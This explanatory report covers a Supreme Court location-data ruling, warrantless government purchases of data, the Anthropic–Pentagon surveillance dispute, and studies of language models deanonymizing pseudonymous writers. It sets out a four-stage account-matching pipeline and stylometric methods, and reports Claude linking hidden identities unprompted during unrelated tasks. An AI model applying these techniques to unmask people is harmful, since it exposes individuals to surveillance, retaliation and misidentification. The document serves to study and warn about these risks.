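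The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid and, if not, whether prosecutors may still use the evidence because the officers relied on the warrant in good faith. It also left room for searches without a warrant in emergencies. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have found the last two stages unlawful because the officers, rather than a judge, chose whom to examine more closely. She noted that they had first asked for further data on all 19 users and had shortened the list only because Google insisted. Google has since moved this data onto users' phones and told the Court it can no longer answer such warrants.

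### What the dissenters objected to

Alito dissented, and Justices Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett each joined parts of his opinion. He called the ruling advisory, arguing that Chatrie would almost certainly lose on good-faith grounds and that Google's change had made the procedure obsolete. He compared Chatrie to a bank customer whose records the police may obtain without a warrant, and argued that people could manage without the service, since only about a third of Google's account holders had turned it on. He also thought that two hours of movements around a public place revealed far less than the records in *Carpenter*. Barrett wrote separately that she accepted *Carpenter* but saw no reasonable expectation of privacy in public movements that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed.

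Alito also attacked the use of cost. He accused the majority of requiring a warrant whenever new technology lets the police easily obtain location data that was once unavailable to them. That rule resembles the permanent baseline that would make nearly every digital technique a search. His complaint can be reconciled with the "difficult and costly" passage he wrote in *Jones*, because he accepted short-term tracking in that case and still did.

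He asked what the ruling meant for Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments, which can reveal as much as a location record. The majority's holding covers only location data, but Kagan compared that data to the emails, photographs and calendars that people keep on company servers. The lower courts will have to decide which other kinds of records the ruling applies to.

### Buying the data instead

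The police in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* compelled a company to hand over its records. An agency can also pay a data broker for location data that phone apps have collected. According to Just Security, agencies argue that *Carpenter* requires a warrant only when they compel a company to produce records, not when they buy data from a willing seller.

Kagan's opinion never mentions purchases, and its wording supports both sides. In one passage she wrote that the police intrude on a protected interest when they "demand" the information, which suggests that compulsion matters. Elsewhere she described the search as acquiring or gaining access to the data, which a buyer also does. She also rejected the argument that people who use their phones in ordinary ways are sharing information that companies may then freely pass to the government. An agency that buys app data relies on something close to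 that argument.

Gorsuch's reasoning might help buyers more. He treated the location history as Chatrie's personal property, partly because Google's terms called it the user's information and let him edit or delete it. Users of an app whose terms allow it to sell their data may have a weaker claim.

Buying data also saves officers the work of getting a warrant, which requires them to write an application and explain to a judge why they expect the search to produce evidence. A single contract can cover millions of people whom nobody suspects of anything, and its price doesn't depend on how many of them an agency later looks up.

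### What counts as mass surveillance

The question became public in early 2026 through a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. Anthropic's contract prohibited using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to replace these limits with permission for "any lawful use". On 26 February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused.

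In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) pointed out that the government may buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He argued that AI can automatically combine these "scattered, individually innocuous" records into a full picture of someone's life, and do so for very large numbers of people. He thought such surveillance was legal only to the extent that the law had not caught up with AI. He supported using Claude for lawful foreign intelligence and gave no example of the Pentagon using AI to build such pictures of Americans.

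The Pentagon's chief technology officer replied that no extra restriction was necessary, because the law and the department's policies already prohibit mass surveillance of Americans. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". OpenAI has said that its agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance.

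These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the Pentagon defines mass domestic surveillance more narrowly. Just Security reports that the Pentagon does not count large purchases of commercial data. The government also excludes foreign intelligence programmes, even though these collect Americans' messages to people abroad. A ban with those exceptions still allows the practice that Amodei described.

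The narrower definition is reasonable in one respect: private companies can buy many of the same records, and not every purchase of a commercial database should count as surveillance. But a government, unlike a company, can use someone's location history to put them on a watchlist or refuse them entry to the country. How an agency uses the records therefore matters more to the people in them than what the purchase is called, and the present rules mostly leave that use to the agencies. A 2024 policy framework for intelligence agencies requires more care with "sensitive" commercial data, but each agency decides whether a dataset contains a "substantial" amount of information about Americans or reveals a "pattern of life". In June 2026, President Trump withdrew his predecessor's separate rules on AI in national security. The memorandum that replaced them requires AI to be used consistently with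 civil liberties, without specifying how.

### Known uses and feared ones

Press reports and documents released by lawmakers show that agencies buy this data. Motherboard reported in 2020 that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. In 2021 the New York Times reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency received location data from smartphones, including some in the United States. Several branches of the military have reportedly paid for a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day and sometimes includes people's browsing history. The Pentagon acknowledges buying commercial data but has not disclosed how much. Immigration and border agencies are also customers. RSN's *US Lawmakers Move to Kill the FBI’s Warrantless Wiretap Access* (2026), a republished news report, mentions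 a $22.8 million contract for CLEAR, a database owned by Thomson Reuters.

Agencies also used software to combine such records long before language models. The immigration agency ICE has used a Palantir tool to link government and commercial databases and find unknown connections between people. Analysts had to sort the information into categories before tools like this could match records by shared identifiers, such as a name or phone number. A language model can work directly from reports, transcripts and posts, and may recognise a person from what they wrote even if no identifier links the records.

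Amodei wrote that the Pentagon and other national security agencies used Claude extensively, including for intelligence analysis. But neither he nor Just Security cites a case in which an agency used a language model to profile Americans from purchased records. Critics fear that an analyst will ask such a system which people in a dataset hold "unAmerican" views or are likely to join a protest. The lack of a known case is weak reassurance because agencies work in secret, but the critics' fear is still about what agencies could do.

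Mistakes would be a serious problem if they did. Suppose an agency searches records on ten million people for 1,000 who are planning violence. If the model finds all 1,000 but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will list about 101,000 people, only 1% of them correctly. Checking each name for one hour would occupy 39 agents for a year. A large agency could spare them, but an hour may be too little to clear an innocent person, and Just Security warns that analysts may fear blame for ignoring a correct warning more than for acting on a false one. Acting on a name still takes officers' time, so limited staff would protect some people on the list, but not necessarily the innocent ones.

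### The lawsuit and the bills

After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared its products a supply chain risk, and the department ordered their removal within 180 days. Anthropic sued, and a federal court in California ruled for the company on a parallel designation. But on 25 September 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld Hegseth's decision 2–1. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found ample support for the department's conclusion that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk.

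On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary almost unchecked power over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. The case concerns the government's power to exclude a supplier, so it will not determine whether agencies need a warrant to buy location data.

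Congress could settle that directly. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped federal agencies from buying certain sensitive data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The Senate never took it up. In March 2026 a bipartisan group including Senators Ron Wyden and Mike Lee introduced the Government Surveillance Reform Act, which also aims to close this gap. *FISA Reform Needs to Happen Now*, from POGO, which campaigns for government accountability, also supports a bill by Lee and Senator Dick Durbin. Congress had enacted neither bill by the start of December.

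Both bills are part of a larger argument over Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each person. Agencies could search the collection for Americans' messages without a warrant. The House refused to extend Section 702, and it lapsed on June 12. The lapse put little pressure on the agencies because the surveillance court had already approved collection until March 2027 (EPIC, *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension*, 2026).

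In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore Section 702. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that on 18 November it was still unclear whether lawmakers would add the renewal to the annual defence bill. Advocacy groups oppose that route and want a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' data. In its *702 Bipartisan Coalition Letter* (2026), the civil liberties group EPIC had already criticised a proposed 18-month extension without reforms because it did nothing about purchases from data brokers. If Congress renews Section 702 on those terms, agencies can keep buying data from brokers without a warrant unless a court rules otherwise.

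## Pseudonymous accounts and what their posts reveal

People who write on forums about an illness, a divorce or a bad employer want strangers to read their posts. They use a pseudonym (an invented name or code in place of the real one) and count on it to keep the posts separate from the rest of their lives. But the posts often contain enough facts to identify the author. Most accounts were protected because nobody would read hundreds of posts to collect those facts.

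### How ordinary facts narrow a crowd

Suppose the woman with the health forum account lives in a metropolitan area of two million people. In separate posts, she reveals that she is a children's nurse, that she keeps bees, and that she grew up abroad. If one resident in 1,000 is a children's nurse, there are 2,000 candidates. If one in 200 of those nurses keeps bees, ten remain, and if one in ten of those grew up abroad, only one remains. She may have thought each fact harmless because at least 2,000 residents share it. The numbers are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the facts are unrelated. If beekeeping were especially popular among children's nurses, more people would fit.

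Lermen and colleagues give the example of a city, a job, a conference and an unusual hobby. Each detail reduces the number of people who could have written the posts, and the combination often fits only one person.

The arithmetic is quick, but collecting the facts used to take hours. Most posts reveal nothing about their author, and the useful ones often give only indirect clues. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, give the example of a Reddit user whose doubt that he would fit comfortably into a Miata, a small sports car, hints at his height. People also joke, exaggerate and contradict themselves. Since no register lists beekeeping nurses, an investigator with a good description still had to look for people who might fit it and rule them out one by one.

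### A profile in thirty seconds

Du and colleagues built AutoProfiler, a system of four agents, to do the reading. One agent plans, one collects a user's posts, one infers personal facts from them in small batches, and one removes contradictions and duplicates. They ran it on 250 very active Reddit users, who had each written about 857 posts and comments in five months. It produced an average of 86 facts per user, even after the researchers discarded the lower-confidence ones. More than half of the facts were sensitive rather than identifying, such as those about health or family life. Fewer than 5% of the users had disclosed an explicit identifier.

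Two of the researchers checked 1,000 of the facts by hand and agreed with every one that the system had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence. Their agreement shows that the facts followed from the posts, but not that they were true, because nobody knew who the users were. To check the system against real biographies, the team used tweets and masked the names, places and numbers in them. Using GPT-4, the system was right about 88% of the attributes it inferred for academics who study privacy, and 90% for doctoral students.

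Analyzing a Twitter profile took about 30 seconds and cost $0.59. Du and colleagues estimate that the same work would take a person about an hour and cost 50 times as much.

*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, a newer study by researchers at ETH Zurich, Cedar Research and METR, tested the saving directly, according to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news article. In one test in the study, which appeared on 1 December, an AI agent spent $16 and did as well as professional private investigators who cost nearly $300, about 19 times as much. The team also had the agent compile full dossiers on about 140 consenting volunteers, for roughly $100 each. The 89 who read theirs rated them 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy on average, and 27% thought the contents could seriously harm them or someone close to them. The agent had uncovered one volunteer's affair by working out that two relationships overlapped.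 The study did not test whether an agent can tell who owns an account, but a searcher can get a dossier like these once the account has a name attached.

AutoProfiler infers personal details about pseudonymous users but does not identify them. To test whether those details were enough to find someone, Du and colleagues took the ten Reddit users who had revealed the most identifying details and entered those details into LinkedIn's search filters by hand. Fewer than five profiles remained for each user. For one user, filtering by location, occupation, education and gender left a single profile, which also matched the user's age and language. AutoProfiler had also inferred that user's marital status and a past family trauma.

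These ten were the easiest cases. Across the whole group, users who shared more sensitive information tended to share fewer identifying details, so the people with the most to lose may be harder to identify than the average suggests.

### Accounts whose owners are known

A fair test of re-identification requires knowing who is behind each account, and people who have stayed anonymous can't tell researchers that without giving up their anonymity. Lermen and colleagues found two ways around this problem.

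One method used Hacker News users who link to their LinkedIn profile from their account, so their identities were already public. The researchers removed everything from the account that would lead straight to its owner, such as names, personal websites and usernames on other sites, and replaced the names of projects the person had founded with general descriptions. They kept the names of colleagues, local cafés and universities, because searching for those finds somebody else or far too many people. The other method split one person's posting history in two and treated the halves as separate accounts, so the researchers knew which halves belonged together without knowing anyone's name.

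They also built a system for matching accounts in bulk, which works in four stages:

1. **Extract.** A language model reads someone's posts and summarises what they reveal about the author.
2. **Search.** Software converts each summary into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then picks the candidates whose numbers are closest.
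3. **Reason.** A language model compares the shortlisted candidates with the target and chooses the most likely match. In some tests it could also decline to choose, and a stronger model checked its choice.
4. **Calibrate.** The system scores how convincing each match is and reports only those above a threshold.

The second stage makes the rest practical by reducing the number of comparisons. In the largest test, comparing 987 people with 89,000 accounts would mean about 88 million pairs, but a shortlist of 100 candidates per person reduces that to 98,700. At a minute per candidate, an investigator could work through one person's shortlist in under two hours, so automating the final judgement saves labour on a task people could already do. Nobody could have drawn up the shortlist by reading 89,000 histories.

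### What the tests found

In the simplest test, which skipped the four stages, an agent with web access received one stripped Hacker News profile at a time and tried to name its owner. It named 226 of 338 people correctly, at $1 to $4 each. Its precision was 90%, so it also gave about 25 wrong names, and it gave no name for the rest.

The agent did less well on Reddit. Of 25 academics whose usernames had originally contained their real names, it identified 13, misidentified five and gave no answer for seven. Of 36 people who had posted their LinkedIn address on a forum about software careers, it identified nine, with one mistake. The researchers think this is because posts about careers are generic once employers and projects are removed.

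The LinkedIn test ran in the opposite direction, starting from a known person and looking for their pseudonymous account, as an employer might. Each of the 987 LinkedIn profiles had a true match among about 89,000 active Hacker News accounts. At 99% precision, the system found 45.1% of the matches, or about 445 people, with four or five mistakes. An older method, taken from a 2008 attack on film ratings that Netflix had released without names, found 0.1%, or one person. It compares fixed lists of attributes, such as employers and programming languages, and gives rare ones more weight. The newer system's search stage alone reached only 4.4%, so at this precision most of the improvement came from the model that compared candidates.

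The 45.1% is a rough figure. In a separate experiment that varied the size of the pool, the researchers reported 33.0% for the full 89,000 accounts at the same precision. Large swings are likely at such a strict setting because it allows very few mistakes, so one or two confident errors can move the threshold a long way. At 90% precision, the two experiments agree closely, at 54.2% and 55.2%.

People who reveal less are much harder to match. Another test used 9,781 Reddit users who had discussed films both in Reddit's main film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones. The researchers treated each user's two sets of posts as separate accounts and tried to match them using only the films mentioned and the user's opinions of them. The system found just 8.5% of the matches at 90% precision, but the result depended heavily on how many films appeared in both sets.

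| Films discussed in both sets | Users | Found at 90% precision | Found at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2 to 4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5 to 9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |
| All | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |

Thousands of people share the same opinion about one film, but a combination of ten opinions is nearly unique. Only 2.5% of the users had that many in common, though, and nearly half had only one.

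The system did far better with whole posting histories. The researchers split each of 5,000 Reddit users' comments into an earlier and a later set, a year apart, and placed the later sets among 10,000 candidates. The system matched 67.3% of users at 90% precision and 38.4% at 99%, compared with 0.4% and 0.2% for the older method. It relied mainly on what people wrote about rather than how they wrote. These figures come from the February 2026 version of the paper. Lermen and colleagues give no figures in their abstract for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and mention the LinkedIn and film tests but not this one.

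### When most accounts have no match

All these precision figures come from tests in which every target had a match to find. A real searcher doesn't have that assurance. The author of a post may not be on LinkedIn at all, or the employee under suspicion may have no secret account. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for what happens then:

precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of targets who have a match in the pool. Among those targets, the true match rate T is the share the system matches correctly, and the wrong match rate W is the share it matches with someone else. The false alarm rate F is the share of targets without a match for whom the system still names someone.

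As an illustration, a system might have a true match rate of 0.45, a wrong match rate of 0.01 and a false alarm rate of 0.001, and run on 100,000 targets.

| Share of targets with a match (π) | Right matches | Wrong matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45,000 | 1,000 | 98% |
| 0.01 | 450 | 109 | about 80% |
| 0.001 | 45 | 101 | 31% |
| 0.0001 | 4 or 5 | 100 | 4% |

The system is equally good in every row, but false alarms outnumber correct results when the people sought are rare enough, as in the earlier example of an agency looking for people who plan violence. A searcher who had read about 98% precision in a published test would trust the names too much in the second row, where one in five is wrong, and far too much in the last.

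When the system names the wrong person, it picks someone who resembles the real author, so that person probably lives in the same city, does the same job and shares some of the same interests. An employer who checks the name against the posts will therefore find that it fits. The person may never learn of the suspicion, and would have no easy way to prove that the account isn't theirs. Models also don't reliably withhold a name when they are unsure. Wen and Li examined cases in which the right person appeared in an agent's search results but the agent gave a different answer. In 81.6% of these cases, the agent named a specific wrong person.

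Someone may also learn the name without looking for it. In constructed cases with 20 hidden identities, Ko and colleagues found that the model Claude 4.5 linked 16 to the right person during tasks in which it was never asked to identify anyone. Someone who gets a name as a by-product of other work has less reason to check it than a detective does.

A searcher can raise the threshold to reduce these errors. Lermen and colleagues calculated that their method could find at least 9% of the matches at 90% precision even if only one Reddit history in 10,000 had a match. They call this surprising, and it may depend on the size of the test. When matches are that rare, 90% precision requires a false alarm rate of about one in a million. The test included 5,000 histories without a match, so the lowest nonzero rate they could observe was one in 5,000. Their calculation works only if none of the 5,000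 produced a false alarm and the true rate is zero or very close to it. But if the true rate were one in 10,000, a test of this size would show no false alarms about 61% of the time, and precision would be about 8% instead of 90%.

How rare matches are depends on the search. A company that wants to know which of its 200 engineers wrote a post has a small pool that probably contains the author. Someone who checks every critic of a government against a database of citizens' social media profiles doesn't know how many of the critics are in it. The same software can be fairly reliable in the first case and dangerous in the second, and users can't tell the difference from the confidence scores alone.

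### How far the results reach

Lermen and colleagues conclude that "the practical obscurity protecting pseudonymous users online no longer holds". Their results support this for people who write a lot about themselves, but are weaker evidence about people who are careful.

The main reason is the choice of subjects. People who had linked their own accounts had no reason to be vague about an employer or a city, as the researchers acknowledge. The same team also tried its agent on interview transcripts from people who had not identified themselves, but had to judge those matches by hand. Splitting one account in two has a different weakness, since a person who deliberately keeps two accounts may behave differently on each. The Reddit users whose histories were split by time had also written at least 200 comments over three years or more. Many people post far less, and Du and colleagues say their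 own system works less well on them.

The figures for very large pools are rough. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. A straight line through the results falls about nine percentage points for every tenfold increase in the pool, which gives 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million. A million is 11 times the largest pool the researchers tested, so the line may be a fair guide at that size, but little evidence supports it at 100 million. For the Reddit histories, the researchers extended a line from 10,000 candidates to a million and got about 35%, which they call a coarse extrapolation. Both lines assume that every target has a match.

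Even so, recall falls so slowly as the crowd grows that a large crowd alone offers little protection. But a searcher still has to obtain the crowd's posts, so Lermen and colleagues advise platforms to restrict bulk access to them.

It is also unclear whether the models inferred people's identities or remembered them from training. Most language models' training data probably includes Hacker News and Reddit, so it may include a user's posts alongside their real name. The researchers argue that memory can't fully explain the results, because giving the model more time to reason raised recall at 99% precision from 36.0% to 45.1% in the LinkedIn test. This is suggestive, but extra reasoning might also help a model use what it remembers.

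Wen and Li separated memory from inference more directly in their invented interviews about real people. The model Kimi K3 searched for the right name before any search result had shown it in 22.4% of the interviews, and found the name through searching in another 19.1%. Without web search, it still got 81% of the first group right, but only 25% of the second. Memory therefore accounted for roughly half of its successes. If something similar is true of Hacker News accounts, the results for those accounts are weaker evidence about forums that AI companies haven't used for training. For people on the big public platforms, it makes little difference whether a model remembered them or worked out who they were.

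But anyone repeating the Hacker News test today would probably find more people than Lermen and colleagues did, because the February paper used models from late 2025 and newer models seem to be better at identifying people. Wen and Li compared several generations of models on 143 interviews that at least one model had already solved. GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model from April 2025, named 42% of the subjects with web search, and GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, named 95% at its highest reasoning setting. The gap overstates the progress, because the models probably differ in size as well as age and the selection of interviews favours success.

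Lermen and colleagues suggest that users ask whether a team of smart investigators could identify them from their posts. If so, a language model probably can too. The question is useful for one account at a time, but hard to answer for ten years of comments that the author has mostly forgotten.

### Anonymous questions to a chatbot

People also tell chatbots things they wouldn't post on a forum, and the company that runs the chatbot usually knows who they are from their account. Several services now offer to hide a customer's identity by passing their prompts on to the AI company without their name or internet address.

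Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?*, tested what happens when somebody uses a chatbot under their own account and then switches to such a service. They sorted real conversations by date, treated the most recent quarter as anonymous, and tried to link each anonymous conversation to a known user's earlier ones. Their method was simpler than the four stages above, as it compared embeddings and mostly picked the nearest one. Early attempts to improve it by adding a language model's judgement didn't help.

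In SWE-Chat, a collection of developers' conversations with coding agents, the researchers linked at least one anonymous conversation to the right person for 50% to 75% of users with an earlier history. In WildChat, a collection of general conversations, they did so for up to 10%. Random guessing would have succeeded for at most 5% of users in SWE-Chat and 1% in WildChat. The developers had about 27 conversations each, nearly four times as many as the WildChat users, which gave the method more to compare. They probably also returned to the same projects. But the SWE-Chat figure is based on only about 30 people, while the WildChat test covered between 500 and 1,500.

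Both results allow the method to name someone wrongly for 10% of the users who had no earlier history, which is 100 times the false alarm rate in the worked example. By the formula, if half of the anonymous users have a history, the method names at least as many WildChat users wrongly as rightly. For SWE-Chat, at best 83% to 88% of the names would be right, falling to between 36% and 45% if only one anonymous user in ten has a history. An AI company might accept such odds for choosing advertisements, but they would be a poor basis for telling the police who had asked a question.

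One correct link can still expose a lot. Pham and colleagues also grouped the anonymous conversations by author without trying to name anyone, and did much better than chance, though with many errors. A company that identifies the author of one conversation in a group therefore has a clue to who wrote the others. Rewriting the prompts to hide identifying details and personal style barely changed the share of users found, partly because one conversation that still reveals its author is enough.

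The study tested whether an AI company could do this and presents no evidence that any company does. The researchers identified somewhat fewer people when they had only older conversations to compare with. If a person has never had a named account, the company has no earlier conversations under their name to match, although it may still notice that the same unidentified person keeps coming back.

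## Anonymous writing and the author's style

The systems in the previous section identified people mainly through facts they had disclosed. A careful writer can leave such facts out, and some anonymous texts, such as a referee's report on a scientific paper or an unsigned complaint about a manager, contain few to begin with. But every writer has to choose words and punctuation, and much of that choice is habit. Stylometry identifies authors by measuring these habits.

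Identifying an anonymous writer by style used to be slow, specialised work. Someone had to have suspects in mind, collect samples of each one's writing and know the statistics. That effort protected almost everyone who wrote anonymously.

### Counting "upon"

Linguists call words such as "of", "which" and "upon" function words, because they hold a sentence together and mean little by themselves. They help reveal who wrote a text because every text is full of them and writers rarely notice how often they use each one. A writer who switches from beekeeping to tax will use mostly different nouns, but will probably use "which" and semicolons about as often as before.

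The best-known success of the method, now more than sixty years old, concerns the Federalist Papers, 85 essays in favour of the US Constitution. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published them in 1787 and 1788 under the shared pseudonym "Publius", and historians could not agree whether Hamilton or Madison wrote twelve of them. Sentence length did not help the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace tell the two men apart, since they averaged 34.55 and 34.59 words. But Hamilton used "upon" about three times in every 1,000 words, and Madison only about once in 5,000.

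Suppose a disputed essay of 2,000 words never uses "upon". At Hamilton's rate the word should appear six times, and if each use is independent of the others, the chance of finding none is e⁻⁶, or about 0.25%. At Madison's rate it should appear 0.4 times, and the chance of finding none is e⁻⁰·⁴, or 67%. The word's absence is therefore about 270 times as likely if Madison wrote the essay as if Hamilton did. Real writers use words in clusters, which weakens the evidence, and Mosteller and Wallace allowed for that. In their 1964 book they combined 30 words and concluded that Madison probably wrote all twelve disputed essays.

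In 2012 Narayanan and colleagues, in *On the Feasibility of Internet-Scale Author Identification*, raised the number of candidates from two writers with plenty of signed work to 100,000 bloggers. Their software picked the right one about 20% of the time. When they let it return no answer, its precision rose above 80%, while its recall fell by about half. The method still required writing samples from every candidate.

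The method can fail even with samples. Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI* recounts the journalist John Carreyrou's search for Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin. Carreyrou found computerised stylometry unsatisfactory and compared vocabulary, hyphenation mistakes and British spellings himself. He settled on the computer scientist Adam Back, who denies being Nakamoto.

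### A columnist tests herself

A user can paste a passage into a language model and ask who wrote it, without supplying a list of suspects or samples of their writing. This is possible because the model's training data already includes text by a vast number of people, often with their names attached.

In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (April 2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper described testing whether AI models could identify her from her unpublished drafts. She gave Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.7 125 words from a column about a Ukrainian television series, and Claude named her as the most likely author. ChatGPT guessed the commentator Matthew Yglesias, and Gemini guessed the blogger Scott Alexander.

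Piper acknowledged that a political column was an easy case, because she is one of the few people who write them, so she tried other genres. Claude also identified her from a progress report on a pupil's schoolwork, which ChatGPT and Gemini attributed to two other writers. Both Claude and ChatGPT identified her from a film review, although she had never published one, and from a college application essay written 15 years earlier. Claude needed about 500 words of a fantasy novel to name her, while ChatGPT attributed it to the fantasy author K.J. Parker.

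Piper had turned off Claude's memory and used its incognito mode, but the service might still have used her account details. She got the same result through the API, the interface programmers use, and a friend got it on his own computer. These checks were sensible. Desai and colleagues, whose larger study is described below, later found that in an early run Anthropic's coding tool quoted the account holder's email address while naming that person as the author.

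Claude failed to identify Piper's friends who had published little under their own names. Given one friend's messages from a group chat, it guessed two other members of the group, one of them Piper. It attributed another friend's writing to a different friend of hers. Piper suspects that people pick up verbal habits from their social circle.

Piper's test shows that a public model could recognise at least one person from a short, unpublished passage in an unfamiliar genre. We can't infer from it how often this works, because she has published constantly for her whole adult life and chose the passages herself. She also didn't measure how often Claude wrongly attributes other people's writing to her, which it did at least once. Techdirt called results like hers "anecdata", which was a fair description in the spring of 2026.

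### One text and no suspects

By December there was much better evidence. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave five models 18,677 texts, one at a time. The models had no web access, no list of candidates and no writing samples. For each text, they had to name an author, explain the choice and state how confident they were.

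Most of the texts were anonymous reviews that researchers had written for ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2020. These reviews had never been public. One of the study's co-authors had helped run the conference and kept the records. He ran the tests on these reviews himself, so his colleagues never saw them. Six researchers contributed another 398 private reviews that they had written. The other texts were public and recent.

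| Texts | Number | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% | 5.4% |
| Other private reviews | 398 | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| Signed reviews in open-review journals | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 5.7% |
| Papers on language technology | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% | 22.5% | 7.6% |
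| Short stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% | 2.4% |
| Reddit comments of 200 words or more | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 5.3% |

The columns show how often each model named the right person. For papers, naming any co-author counted as correct. The figures for journal reviews are low partly because a detector flagged 770 of them as written by AI, and Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for only 3.5% of those, compared with 39.3% of the rest.

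In the Reddit test, the model had to give the commenter's username, which anyone can see next to the comment, so a right answer doesn't reveal a real name. Recognising the writer matters when the same person writes somewhere without that username. The share of comments correctly attributed overstates the share of people identified, because active users contributed more comments and were easier to recognise. Fable 5.2 identified 26% of the 860 users at least once.

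Longer texts were usually easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 13.8% of stories under 500 words and 43.3% of those over 4,000, though each group had only about 30 stories. Among the six researchers' private reviews, it named the writer of 68% of ordinary reviews but only 31% of meta-reviews, the much shorter summaries that senior reviewers write.

Fable 5.2's stated confidence was also a fairly good guide to which of its answers were right. On the public texts, it was right 27% of the time overall. It gave a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. A searcher who kept only these answers would still have about four-fifths of the correct names. Filtering by confidence doesn't work with every model. DeepSeek gave a confidence of 25% or more for 72% of its answers, and 7.4% of those answers were right.

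Asking the model repeatedly also helps identify authors. Desai and colleagues ran the Reddit test five times with Fable 5.2. It gave the same name every time for 404 comments, and 310 of those names (77%) were right.

The researchers estimate that this part of the study cost about $2,700, or roughly three cents per answer, although the estimate leaves out some runs. By the formula in the first section, a search at that price is worth running if a correct name is worth ten cents and the model succeeds one time in three. No human investigator could have done the same job, even for more money, because nobody knows the prose of 3,342 different reviewers.

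### Remembering the text or the writer

As with the Hacker News accounts, the models might have seen the texts in training with the author's name attached. The private reviews largely rule this out, since the reviewers' identities had never been public. The public texts all appeared after 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, so that model can't have seen them in training. This is slightly less certain for Fable 5.2, which came out about ten days after the researchers finished collecting the texts. But its stated knowledge cutoff is in June, and it did best of all on the private reviews.

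The models' success seems to depend on how familiar they are with the writer. Desai and colleagues gave each model only a name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0, and 76% of those by people it rated 3. Opus 5.5's rating was a better predictor of which Reddit users it would recognise than the number of comments they had posted.

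Familiarity probably also explains some odd differences between forums. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 79% of comments in a forum about the programming language C++, but only 13% in one about anthropology. The researchers suggest that AI companies may train more heavily on programming forums because they want models that write good code.

### Style or subject?

None of this establishes that the models recognise style, because a paper's subject can also point to its authors. An obscure problem may have only three groups in the world working on it. To measure how much the subject reveals, Desai and colleagues took 34 recent papers written by people and asked Opus 5.5 to name two researchers who work on each topic. It named a co-author for 12% of the papers when given five keywords, and for 53% when given the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked who wrote it, the model succeeded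 for 76%. For papers, at least, much of what looks like recognising an author was therefore knowledge of the field.

In reviews, by contrast, the topic alone rarely identifies the writer. Opus 5.5 guessed the reviewer 2% of the time from the title and abstract of the paper under review, and 28% of the time from the review itself. Part of that gap still comes from content, because reviewers reveal what they know and which work they admire, often including their own. Fable 5.2 correctly named 80% of the journal reviewers who cited themselves and 17% of those who didn't. But only 106 reviews contained a self-citation, so they account for about a quarter of its correct identifications.

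When another model reworded the texts while keeping their meaning, Opus 5.5's success rate fell from 41% to about 16% on the private reviews, but only from 35% to 31% on papers. Wording seems to matter much more for reviews than for papers.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, came closer to testing style alone. Their agent measures twelve features of a news article, including average word length, punctuation and the share of words that occur only once. Almost none of these features depend on the topic. The agent passes the measurements to GPT-4.1, a language model that judges whether two sets of articles have the same author.

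In the simplest test, one suspect had written half of the articles. The researchers scored the agent with F1, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. They treated a score not far above 0.5 as close to guessing.

| Suspects | Sample articles per suspect | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.674 |
| 1 | 500 | 0.827 |
| 3 | 500 | 0.595 |
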